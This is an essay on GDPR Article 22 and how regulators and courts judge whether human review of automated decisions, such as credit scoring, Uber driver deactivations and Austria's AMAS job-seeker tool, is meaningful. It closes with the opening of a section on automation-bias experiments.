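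Impact assessments are more useful here. An organisation must carry one out before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the assessment must consider discrimination. His example of processing that the GDPR presumes to be risky is a fully automated decision with serious effects, but Article 35(3)(a) is broader. It covers systematic and extensive evaluation of people "based on automated processing", not "solely" on it, that leads to significant decisions. The Article 29 Working Party also read it as including decisions that are not wholly automated. A bank that scores all its applicants therefore cannot avoid the assessment by having clerks take part in the decisions.

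An impact assessment can protect people who never complain, which the right to contest cannot do. But the GDPR does not require the bank to publish the assessment, and our applicant would not learn from it why she was refused. The bank might respond to the assessment by removing postcodes from its model, or it might record the risk and consider it acceptable.

Discrimination law also applies to both banks. It prohibits practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended this. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that such discrimination is hard to discover, because a customer who is refused a loan cannot see how many women the bank refuses. The customer still cannot see this when a clerk signs the decision. In the public sector, administrative law may help keep procedures fair, so losing the Article 22 safeguards may matter less to someone refused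 a benefit than to someone refused a loan.

The first step of the critics' argument therefore holds, as long as it isn't taken to mean that human review removes all data protection. The applicant keeps her rights over the data but loses the requirement that the bank justify automating the decision, the right to challenge the outcome, and the explanation of how her data led to the result.

### A clerk who only signs and a clerk who decides

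Legally, the safeguards still apply when a human takes part in name only. The Article 29 Working Party required human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". Green also quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which stated in 2020 that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. On this view, the second step of the argument is wrong about reviewers who take part in name only, who are the ones the critics worry about.

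If the second bank's clerk signs every refusal without reading it, the bank is making solely automated decisions. It may have no valid exception that allows them, and it has failed to give applicants the information and rights they were due. The maximum fine for breaching people's rights under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How much the bank risks by relying on empty reviews depends on how likely it is to be caught.

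An applicant is unlikely to discover that a bank's human review is inadequate. She sees a signature, but not how long the clerk looked at her file or how often clerks at this bank disagree with the score. The GDPR's information duties offer little help, because the bank itself first judges whether Article 22 applies, and it can get this wrong even in good faith. If it decides that its clerks do enough to take the decision outside Article 22, it will see no duty to tell her that the decision was automated or to explain the logic, so she never receives the information that might have made her suspicious.

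A data protection authority can find out more, because the GDPR empowers it to demand all the information it needs from an organisation, which could include records of how long clerks spend on each file. But the authority needs a reason to look, and in 2020 Zuiderveen Borgesius described these authorities as overburdened. The third step of the argument, that empty review is cheap and hard to see, is therefore the strongest, and the incentive in the fourth step depends on it. Stricter wording about token reviewers would do little to reduce that incentive if nobody checked what the reviewers did.

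An incentive does not show how many organisations act on it. Green writes only that such laws "may" encourage rubber-stamping, and he surveyed policies, not workplaces. A bank might also employ clerks because customers like them, or because its managers don't trust the program.

Another defence of Article 22 is that it is meant to reward organisations for involving people. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, see a clear preference in the GDPR for systems with a human in the loop. If the second bank's clerks read each file, question doubtful scores and overturn some of them, the rule has worked, because a person has checked the applicant's case before a refusal could harm her and without her having to ask. Green notes that a later remedy can be slow and burdensome, and that the harm from a wrong decision continues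 in the meantime.

Real review can be better than a right to complain that hardly anyone uses, but it is a different protection. A conscientious clerk who finds an unpaid debt in the applicant's file may have good reason to refuse her. The clerk doesn't know that the debt belongs to her namesake, and Article 22 does not require the bank to ask for her account. If the program had refused her, she could have insisted on giving it. The second step of the argument is therefore correct for honest review, and the applicant can lose something even when nobody tries to evade the law.

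Whether this loss is unjust depends on the comparison. Bank customers refused by a loan officer before computers were used had no right under Article 22 either, so an applicant refused by a clerk who has read a computer's score is no worse off than they were. But those loan officers had no score to defer to. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that many of the discrimination risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated, because people may defer to the computer. If the danger comes from the score, it makes little sense for the right to an explanation to disappear when a clerk reads it. The GDPR could have required careful review before the decision and also allowed a challenge afterwards. Banks would then have to explain and reconsider far more refusals, which would cost money, but much of the information they need should already be in the file the clerk has read.

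## Deciding whether the human's part is large enough

A clerk may sign refusals unread, question every doubtful score, or do something in between, and the GDPR has no rule on how much review is enough. The Article 29 Working Party addressed this briefly in its guidelines, revised in February 2018, writing that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

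Several authorities have since turned those sentences into longer tests. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, sets out its criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which finalised it in July 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). In the UK, a recent statute defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes a reading of that phrase.

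None of this guidance binds a court. The EDPS states that its 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation and that its checklist is not a formal compliance test. The Dutch regulator says its document is not a checklist, and several organisations that answered its consultation asked what legal status it had, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The ICO published its text as a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (Inside Privacy, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, so anyone who relies on the draft should check whether the ICO has replaced it.

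Despite their differences, the authorities ask much the same things, and their questions can be put in a working order.

1. What is the decision about this person, and when does it take effect?
2. Who could change it before then?
3. Are those people free to change it, in practice as well as on paper?
4. Do they understand both the subject and the system?
5. Do they have the information they need?
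6. Do they have enough time for each case?
7. What do they actually do?

If nobody could have changed the decision before it took effect, it is solely automated and the later questions don't matter.

### The decision and the moment it takes effect

An organisation may point to a human at the end of its process even though the process ended earlier for some people. Suppose a program rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a manager interviews the other 100. The manager takes part only in the decisions about those 100. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a survey of European decisions, Mike (2026) argues that such filtering significantly affects people's job prospects. Whether the human's part is large enough therefore has to be decided separately for each group the system treats differently.

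Public authorities face the same problem when a program selects people for investigation. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities may do this without specific legislation if they first address the risk of discrimination and a human then meaningfully assesses whether consequences should follow. This works only if the selection itself does no serious harm. If someone's benefit stops as soon as the program flags them, an official who reviews the file a week later cannot prevent the harm.

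Review that happens only after a customer complains also comes too late. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides in real time whether to raise customers' credit limits. The AEPD adds that some decisions, such as whether to let a passenger board a flight, take effect too fast for anyone to step in.

The authorities agree less about what a decision is. The ICO's draft excludes cases in which a system only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. In 2019 the Finnish regulator took a broader view of another simple rule, an age limit. As Mike recounts, it held that the lender Svea Ekonomi came within Article 22 when it automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age. The ICO would probably not treat a refused loan like a refused payment card, since it lists the automatic refusal of online credit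 as a significant decision. But lenders could still use its draft to argue that refusing a loan under a simple rule is not a decision.

### People who do not count

The people who designed or built the system do not count as taking part in its decisions. The ICO reasons that they finished their work long before the system assessed any particular applicant, so they could not have changed that applicant's outcome. The Italian regulator reached the same conclusion in June 2021. According to Mike, the food delivery company Foodinho argued that its system fell outside Article 22 because employees had set its parameters by hand. The regulator rejected this because the system then applied those parameters to riders without anyone looking at individual cases.

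The EDPS lists design among the stages at which human judgement can help, but it is discussing how to make systems safer. A well-designed system can still make solely automated decisions, so a company should not cite that passage to show that its decisions fall outside Article 22.

The ICO also does not count entering the data as human involvement in a decision. It does not accept occasional spot checks either, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If a bank checks one loan refusal in ten, for example, nobody has reviewed the other nine. The EDPS recommends sampling, such as 10% of decision logs, but as a way to audit the people who review decisions.

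Someone may also handle every case without having a say in the decisions. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. An algorithm predicts the risk of reoffending, a judge decides, and a prison officer carries out the decision. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision, so only the judge could count as the human in this process.

### Authority, competence, information and time

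A reviewer may lack in practice the authority that her job description gives her. The Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system. The regulator also cites research on Polish employment offices, where staff rarely corrected the profiles that a program assigned to job seekers. A trainer had warned them not to, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

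The AEPD looks for similar pressures, such as managers discouraging staff from questioning a system they have spent heavily on, or the organisation limiting how many results staff can dispute. An investigator should therefore ask reviewers what happened the last time one of them disagreed with the system. If nobody can remember an occasion, the formal power to disagree is weak evidence that the human's part is large enough.

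A competent reviewer has to understand both the subject and the system. The Dutch regulator suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know which factors it uses, and how often it is wrong. A loan officer with twenty years' experience could still fall short if nobody has told her what the score measures. In fields such as medicine, where one person may not be able to master both, the regulator suggests a team. It also cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not accept the algorithm's results uncritically.

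The authorities differ most on what information the reviewer should consider. The Dutch regulator builds on the Article 29 Working Party's example of a human who weighs factors besides the system's recommendation. It considers that a decision could still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter. The ICO asks for less, namely that the reviewer consider the data and factors on which the decision was based.

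Two very similar examples show the difference. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO calls meaningful human involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

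The Dutch version is the better test of whether the human adds anything. A manager who sees only the clocking-in records can confirm that the employee was late but cannot find out why. For the same reason, the clerk in our loan example would not notice that the debt belonged to a namesake. The Dutch regulator acknowledges that asking people for more information can be intrusive, and the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need.

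Time is the easiest condition to check because it only takes arithmetic. The AEPD describes a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. Over eight hours, that means reading and analysing about 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible, however well qualified the reviewer is. No authority sets a minimum number of minutes. The Dutch regulator says the right amount depends on the context, and the EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift.

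### What the reviewers actually do

Reviewers may approve every decision even when they have the power, training, information and time to disagree. The Article 29 Working Party required them to have actual influence on the result, but did not explain how to tell whether a reviewer who almost always agrees has such influence.

The Dutch regulator recommends tracking the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change, but only as a starting point for further investigation. Suppose clerks at a bank reverse two refusals in every thousand. If the program wrongly refuses three applicants in a thousand and the clerks reverse the right two, they are doing well. If it wrongly refuses fifty, they miss nearly all of them. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it has to be read alongside a measure of how often the program is wrong.

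The EDPS takes a more cautious approach, advising a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it were deciding alone and organise its oversight accordingly. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The presumption is advice on good practice, and the EDPS expressly says that it is not classifying all such tools as automated decision-making.

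The EDPS also defines "meaningful" involvement differently from the regulators interpreting Article 22, as involvement that improves the decisions. A loan officer who studies every file but whose changes make the bank's decisions slightly worse would fail that definition. Article 22 would probably still not apply, because a human makes the decisions. An organisation can therefore satisfy the legal test with reviewers who do not improve its decisions, and it should not present legal compliance as evidence that its reviews work.

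The guidance also leaves open how to weigh the conditions together. The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about someone, but it calls the list non-exhaustive, and the Dutch regulator says not all of its own questions suit every process. Under all of these documents, it is hard to decide whether a clerk with full authority and good training but only ninety seconds for each file plays a large enough part.

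### The Uber and Ola drivers

The best-known dispute about human involvement began when a group of London drivers, supported by their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the drivers wanted an explanation of how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a summary of the later appeal judgment, nobody at the company had spoken to them or heard their side.

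The drivers relied on Article 15(1)(h), the right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Uber answered that people had made these decisions. It said its software only detected signs of possible fraud, and specialists in its Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. Two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court concluded that humans had played a meaningful part in the dismissals, because Uber had described a procedure with human investigators and the drivers had not rebutted that description in enough detail. The drivers were in a poor position to rebut it, since they had never dealt with Uber's Risk team and had no access to its files.

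The same court also considered decisions in which no human took part. Mike reports that the court found Uber's temporary blocks on drivers' accounts after a fraud signal did not affect drivers seriously enough, because Uber could reverse the blocks. The automatic allocation of rides had only short-term economic effects. Ola's automatic fines for poor performance did meet the threshold, because they were penalties that altered drivers' contractual rights. Because Uber could point to a human's part in its dismissals, it won even though drivers lost their livelihood, while Ola lost over fines that cost each driver relatively little.

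The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on the dismissals on 4 April 2023, applying the Working Party's standard that human involvement must be more than a token. Uber still maintained that the Risk team had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court found that Uber had not shown this was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The court had no examples or figures showing that the Risk team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. Such evidence would have shown that the team listened to drivers and that the outcome was open. None of the guidance formally requires a conversation, and an investigator could clear some drivers from trip records alone. But a driver's own explanation is clearly relevant to an accusation of fraud, and Uber had dismissed these drivers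 without asking for one.

Mike concludes that Uber's remote reviewers "plainly did not meet" the standard. That goes a little further than the court needed to. The court only had to find that Uber had failed to show that the staff in Kraków had done enough, not establish what they had actually done, so another company with an identical team and better records might have won.

The drivers' successful appeal gave them a right to information, including the factors behind the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried, but it did not give them their jobs back. Metikoš notes that the court refused to let the companies withhold everything as a trade secret. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the District Court found Uber had still not properly explained the dismissals of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and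 had run up €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 due for each further day of non-compliance.

Uber also faces a Dutch class action over other decisions. The foundation WIE International alleges that the company's system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human intervention, in breach of Article 22.

### Professors, bank staff and moderators

Other authorities have also had to assess human reviewers, with different results. Mike describes a Portuguese university that planned to monitor exams with software that would analyse webcam footage and score the likelihood of cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that the professors had the final word, but the Portuguese data protection authority disagreed in May 2021. The professors had no guidelines for interpreting the scores or criteria for departing from them, so they might routinely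 confirm the system's results.

That decision is stricter than it may look. The professors had authority and knew their subject and their students, but they had no way to tell a good score from a bad one. The regulator was also assessing a plan, so it had to predict how professors would behave rather than look at what they had done.

The AEPD found real human involvement in two Spanish cases. In January 2021 it decided that CaixaBank's profiling of customers was not solely automated decision-making, because employees used their own judgement when making individual credit and pricing decisions. The bank still had to pay €6 million for telling customers too little about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent. In 2022 the AEPD found no breach of Article 22 by the dating app Grindr, whose employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts.

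Mike doubts that the second result should be followed without a closer look at the facts. Staff at a platform that moderates millions of items a day may have no realistic chance to form their own view of each one. The doubt seems justified, because the AEPD's own criteria include having enough time for every decision. Employees did analyse the signals, but that doesn't show how much they could contribute.

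### Who must prove it, and how an outsider can find out

Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify who has to prove that a human took part. The strongest argument for placing the burden on the controller comes from Article 5(2), which makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. Lazcoz and de Hert build on this duty and see impact assessments as the place to document human intervention.

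The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whose view Mike reports, also puts the burden of proof on the controller. Under his test, a decision is solely automated unless the controller shows that a human intervened specifically and materially in that case, in a way that would have altered the outcome. The controller should carry this burden, since it has the logs and employs the reviewers. But the last condition is too demanding if it means that the result must have changed, because a clerk who studies a file carefully and agrees with the score could never satisfy it. A more sensible test would be whether her review could have changed the result.

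The Uber case shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof, since each side lost when the court placed that burden on it. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the Amsterdam ruling, so a claimant elsewhere cannot be sure which approach a judge will take.

Regulators can treat a lack of proof that human involvement is meaningful as a problem in itself. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the country's tax administration, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to test its automated selection tools (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). In its reply, the Belastingdienst said one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The Article 29 Working Party told controllers years ago to record in their impact assessments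 how far humans are involved and at what stage, and the ICO, in its draft, tells them to keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision.

It is harder for someone outside the organisation to judge whether the human's part was large enough. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about the human in the loop. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made this worse in one respect by holding that the right to information about the logic behind a decision applies only if the decision was solely automated. On a strict reading, a driver must show that no human played a real part before he can demand the information that might show it. The drivers avoided this problem only because the court expected Uber to prove its claim.

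Metikoš criticises that reading. He notes that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information even though the decision was not solely automated, and he hopes the Austrian view will prevail. Mike reported in 2026 that national courts were still divided on the point.

An applicant who suspects that nobody read her file can still ask the bank who reviewed it, when, and whether that person could have reached a different result. The bank may decline to answer. A rejection that arrives seconds after she applies is good evidence that no one assessed her case, but one that arrives two days later proves little, because her file may have sat unread in the meantime. If she complains to the data protection authority, it can demand the records that she cannot see. She can also join with others, as the drivers did through their union, and ask a court to make the bank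 prove what its reviewers do.

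## Scores that one organisation produces and another acts on

The bank in our example has so far scored its own applicants, but many lenders buy scores from a credit agency. Both organisations then contribute to a refusal, and each can deny that it took a solely automated decision. The agency can say that it only calculated a number and left the decision to the bank, and the bank can say that an employee refused the loan. If both are right, the applicant has none of the Article 22 safeguards, even though she was refused because of a number that no human checked. Such a number is an upstream score, which one organisation or department produces and another acts on.

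### The German ruling of 2014

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, accepted the agency's position on this in its 2014 SCHUFA ruling. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2014), a regional data protection authority, the woman who sued and lost had initially failed to get a car loan because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her.

According to the law firm Hunton, the dispute was about how SCHUFA's algorithm weighted different factors and how it formed the groups it compared people with. The court required SCHUFA to disclose the personal data it had used but let it keep the formula, the weights and the comparison groups secret. Blasek (2025) notes that the court put trade secrets ahead of transparency because it believed the legislature intended this.

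The court saw SCHUFA's program as merely preparing a human's decision, so the bank employee's involvement helped both companies. Her part in the refusal took the bank's decision outside the rule. It also protected SCHUFA, which on this view had made no decision.

### The EU court's judgment on SCHUFA

The case that changed this began similarly, when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

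The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn and answered yes. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.

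The court then dealt in a single paragraph with whether the decision was solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question. The bank employees' actions were irrelevant at this point because, if the score is the decision, an employee who reads it afterwards has taken no part in it.

The bank's conduct matters only for the last condition, that the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that a score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant.

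The German text of the judgment is the authentic one, because German was the language of the case. It uses the same word, *maßgeblich* (roughly "decisive"), where the English version says "draws strongly" and where it says the score plays "a determining role". The English wording can suggest a second, stricter threshold that the German does not contain. A lawyer who relies on "draws strongly" may therefore be setting the threshold too low.

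The CJEU's main reason was that any other reading would invite circumvention. If only the bank's refusal could count as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would escape Article 22 however much it influenced the result. The agency would also not owe the applicant an explanation, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might owe her one if its own decision was automated, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

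The CJEU took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not itself investigate how lenders use SCHUFA's scores. A court in another case can therefore find that a different client relies on the score much less. Most of the later litigation has been about how much the client relies on the score.

### What the applicant can demand, and from whom

Suppose our applicant's bank buys its scores from an agency and refuses nearly everyone whose score is low. Her score is low, and a clerk reads her file and refuses her. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency has made an automated decision about her, even if the clerk was involved enough that the bank's own decision falls outside Article 22.

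A person turned away because of a score can ask the agency that produced it for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU placed the duty to explain on the company that had calculated CK's rating, although the phone operator had turned her away. Soon afterwards the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert its members to the ruling.

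If the agency relies on her consent or on an authorising law, she can also have a person there review the score. This could help, because the namesake's debt may well be in the agency's records. But that person can only correct the score. The SCHUFA judgment does not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan, so she may have to apply again with a better score.

The agency also needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and the contract exception fits poorly because the person being scored has no contract with the agency. The English text refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the bank, but the German text has *the* controller, which suggests that the agency cannot rely on someone else's contract. On that reading, the agency needs consent or an authorising law.

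In one Austrian case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically turned down a customer after receiving a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Nobody had told the customer about any of this, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* by noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaint. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian regulator found that KSV1870's scoring was itself a prohibited automated decision and ordered both companies to disclose more.

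The regulator barred KSV1870 from scoring this customer for use in automated decisions without the customer's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The order protects only one person, and the case was easy because no human took part at either company. The case doesn't show what the regulator would have done if a clerk at the energy supplier had signed the refusal.

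### Germany looks for a legal basis

Agencies would not need everyone's consent if a law authorised scoring, and Germany already had one that might qualify. Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows a business to use a score when deciding about a contract if the score comes from a scientifically recognised statistical method, the data are demonstrably relevant, and the score is not based on addresses alone.

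Section 31 regulates how businesses use a score, but SCHUFA calculates it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the section could authorise scoring, and the CJEU left that court to decide. If the section could not authorise it, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court had still not ruled in February 2024, according to *EuGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Scoring* (Rosenthal and Selz, 2024).

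In 2024, the German government proposed a new section 37a that expressly referred to the exception for decisions authorised by law. The Bundestag did not pass the bill before its term ended early the following year.

Even a well-drafted law could solve only part of the problem, because an agency would still need an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. The CJEU held that a member state may not add its own rules on when an agency's legitimate interests provide that basis, or decide in advance how those interests weigh against the person's.

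### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

In the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another issued the refusal. Two weeks after that judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied it to a score used only within the organisation that produced it.

The case concerned AMAS, the tool that Austria's public employment service had defended as a "second opinion". AMAS estimated how likely a job seeker was to find work, using ten kinds of information, including age group, gender, health impairments and care responsibilities, but not motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. Advisers were to discuss the result with each job seeker and make the final choice of group.

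The choice meant that people with low prospects could use 90–95% of the support on offer but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the use of AMAS from January 2021, when advisers would have had to start using it. The authority was concerned that advisers would routinely adopt the score, partly because the employment service was shortening their consultations. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that Article 22 did not apply because the advisers made the final decision.

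The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It observed that the score in the SCHUFA case was a decision even though the lender also had the final say. The employment service had trained its advisers not to accept results unquestioningly, which might show that the grouping did not rest *exclusively* on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive. The court sent the case back because nobody had established which other factors the advisers considered and how much weight they gave them.

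This test goes further than regulators' tests of meaningful human involvement. An adviser may interview a job seeker, think about the case and still let the score determine the outcome. A regulator might find her involvement meaningful, while the Austrian court could find that AMAS had made the decision. The result is close to the ban on "predominantly" automated profiling that the European Parliament wanted in 2014 but did not get.

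The extension to a single organisation is open to challenge. The CJEU expressly linked the risk of circumvention to cases involving "three stakeholders", and it argued in part that a lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The employment service had both the score and the job seeker's file, so it could have explained everything. The concern about circumvention still applies, because an organisation can avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two of its own departments as easily as by buying a score. Courts outside Austria don't have to follow the Verwaltungsgerichtshof and might decide differently.

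When the case came back in September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land reports that the court found the advisers' involvement "substantive in nature". Advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, and they were authorised and sometimes obliged to depart from the score. AMAS could not overwrite their corrections. Each office had someone who could check a doubtful result, and the service monitored whether advisers were simply accepting the tool's scores.

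These are good safeguards, and the interview in particular gave advisers information that AMAS lacked. But they are mostly rules and controls, which show only what the service wanted its advisers to do. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations anyway. Figures on how often advisers changed the group AMAS had assigned during the pilot, which began at the end of 2018, would have been more convincing.

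The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The tool will not return, because the service had to delete all the AMAS data, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

### How to prove that a score was decisive

The CJEU gave no percentage above which reliance becomes decisive. "Almost all cases" was enough, but it may not be the minimum. Counting refusals also doesn't show whether staff relied on the score or merely agreed with it. If a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores, its clerks may have followed the score without thinking, or they may have seen the same unpaid bills in the files and would have refused 190 of these people anyway. The most informative files are those where the score and the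 rest of the evidence support different decisions.

An applicant has none of this information, so the burden of proof matters as much as it did for the Uber drivers. German courts have disagreed about who bears it. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court presumed that a client who pays for a score relies on it decisively, unless someone proves otherwise. Less than three months later, in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich appeal court would not order an agency to stop scoring a person who had not shown that any decision rested mainly on the score.

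The Bayreuth presumption helps the person who knows least, but paying for a score is weak evidence of relying on it, since a bank may treat the score as one consideration among several. The presumption is also harder on a credit agency than a similar rule would be on Uber. Uber employed its own reviewers and had their records, while the agency would have to get the evidence from its client.

Austria now requires proof of an actual decision about the person scored. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) heard the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his rating. The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor ratings pay by invoice or in instalments, and that the agency's score was generally a decisive factor for its clients. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof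 held that the possibility that a score had harmed the man was not enough, and it annulled the ruling because the lower court had not found that anyone had taken a particular decision about him.

This is consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, since OQ could point to a loan she had been denied. It also makes some sense, because Article 22 concerns decisions and the man might have been offered every way to pay. But it is hard on people who ask because they don't know what happened. Our applicant can ask the agency which companies received her score, which the GDPR entitles her to know, and then ask the bank to confirm in writing that it refused her because of the score. The bank may not cooperate. Blasek describes applicants who received only general information about how scores work, after both the bank and the agency declined to explain the applicants' own scores.

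It is also unclear how serious a decision's consequences must be for Article 22 to apply. MLex (2025) reports that Austria's Supreme Court has asked the CJEU whether the article covers an online shop's automatic refusal of certain payment options, after a consumer association sued the retailer Universal Versand. According to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules*, the dispute depends on whether losing such an option significantly affects a customer. If it doesn't, many of the scores that retailers use every day will remain outside Article 22, however strictly the retailers follow them.

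### Duties that depend on someone else's conduct

An agency may send the same score to two banks. The first bank refuses everyone below a certain number, while the second asks for payslips and often lends anyway. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency makes an automated decision when it sends the score to the first bank but not to the second, although it has done the same work for both. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, an analysis by the German think tank cep, raised this difficulty within weeks of the ruling. It found it unclear when a bank stops relying decisively on a score and how anyone could prove it.

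This is a serious objection to the prohibition. An agency that misjudges a client's practices may be scoring people unlawfully without knowing it, and being cautious won't give it a legal basis. The objection is much weaker against the duty to explain. An agency that can explain its scores to the first bank's applicants can also explain them to the second bank's, and the GDPR doesn't forbid it from telling people more than it must.

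The reply, which cep also gives, is that the judgment closes a gap that opens whenever three parties are involved. Legislators could close part of that gap another way, by requiring banks that can't explain the scores they buy to get an explanation from the agency and pass it on. This would work where the bank's own decision is automated. But where a clerk makes the decision, the bank owes no explanation under Article 22, so it would have nothing to pass on. Of the two approaches, only the CJEU's helps those applicants.

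Credit agencies choose their clients and write the contracts, so they can require a bank to disclose how it uses low scores and to report any change. But an agency might settle for a clause in which the bank promises never to rely mainly on the score. A bank could make that promise as easily as a clerk can sign off an automated decision. A data protection authority could test it by comparing the agency's scores with the bank's loan refusals, then reading the files of applicants with low scores but otherwise good records.

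## What experiments show about human reviewers

By comparing a credit agency's scores with a bank's refusals, an authority can see how often clerks follow the score, but it can't easily tell how often they should have, because nobody knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases with a known answer. They can also plant wrong or biased recommendations among those cases and have a second group decide the same cases without the system. But experiments are less realistic, since many participants are volunteers recruited online, and nobody loses a home or a job because of a wrong decision.

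### Trusting the computer over the instruments

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. It is much older than today's AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had already documented it well in aviation.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students carried out a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and one group also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the group without it did better at monitoring.

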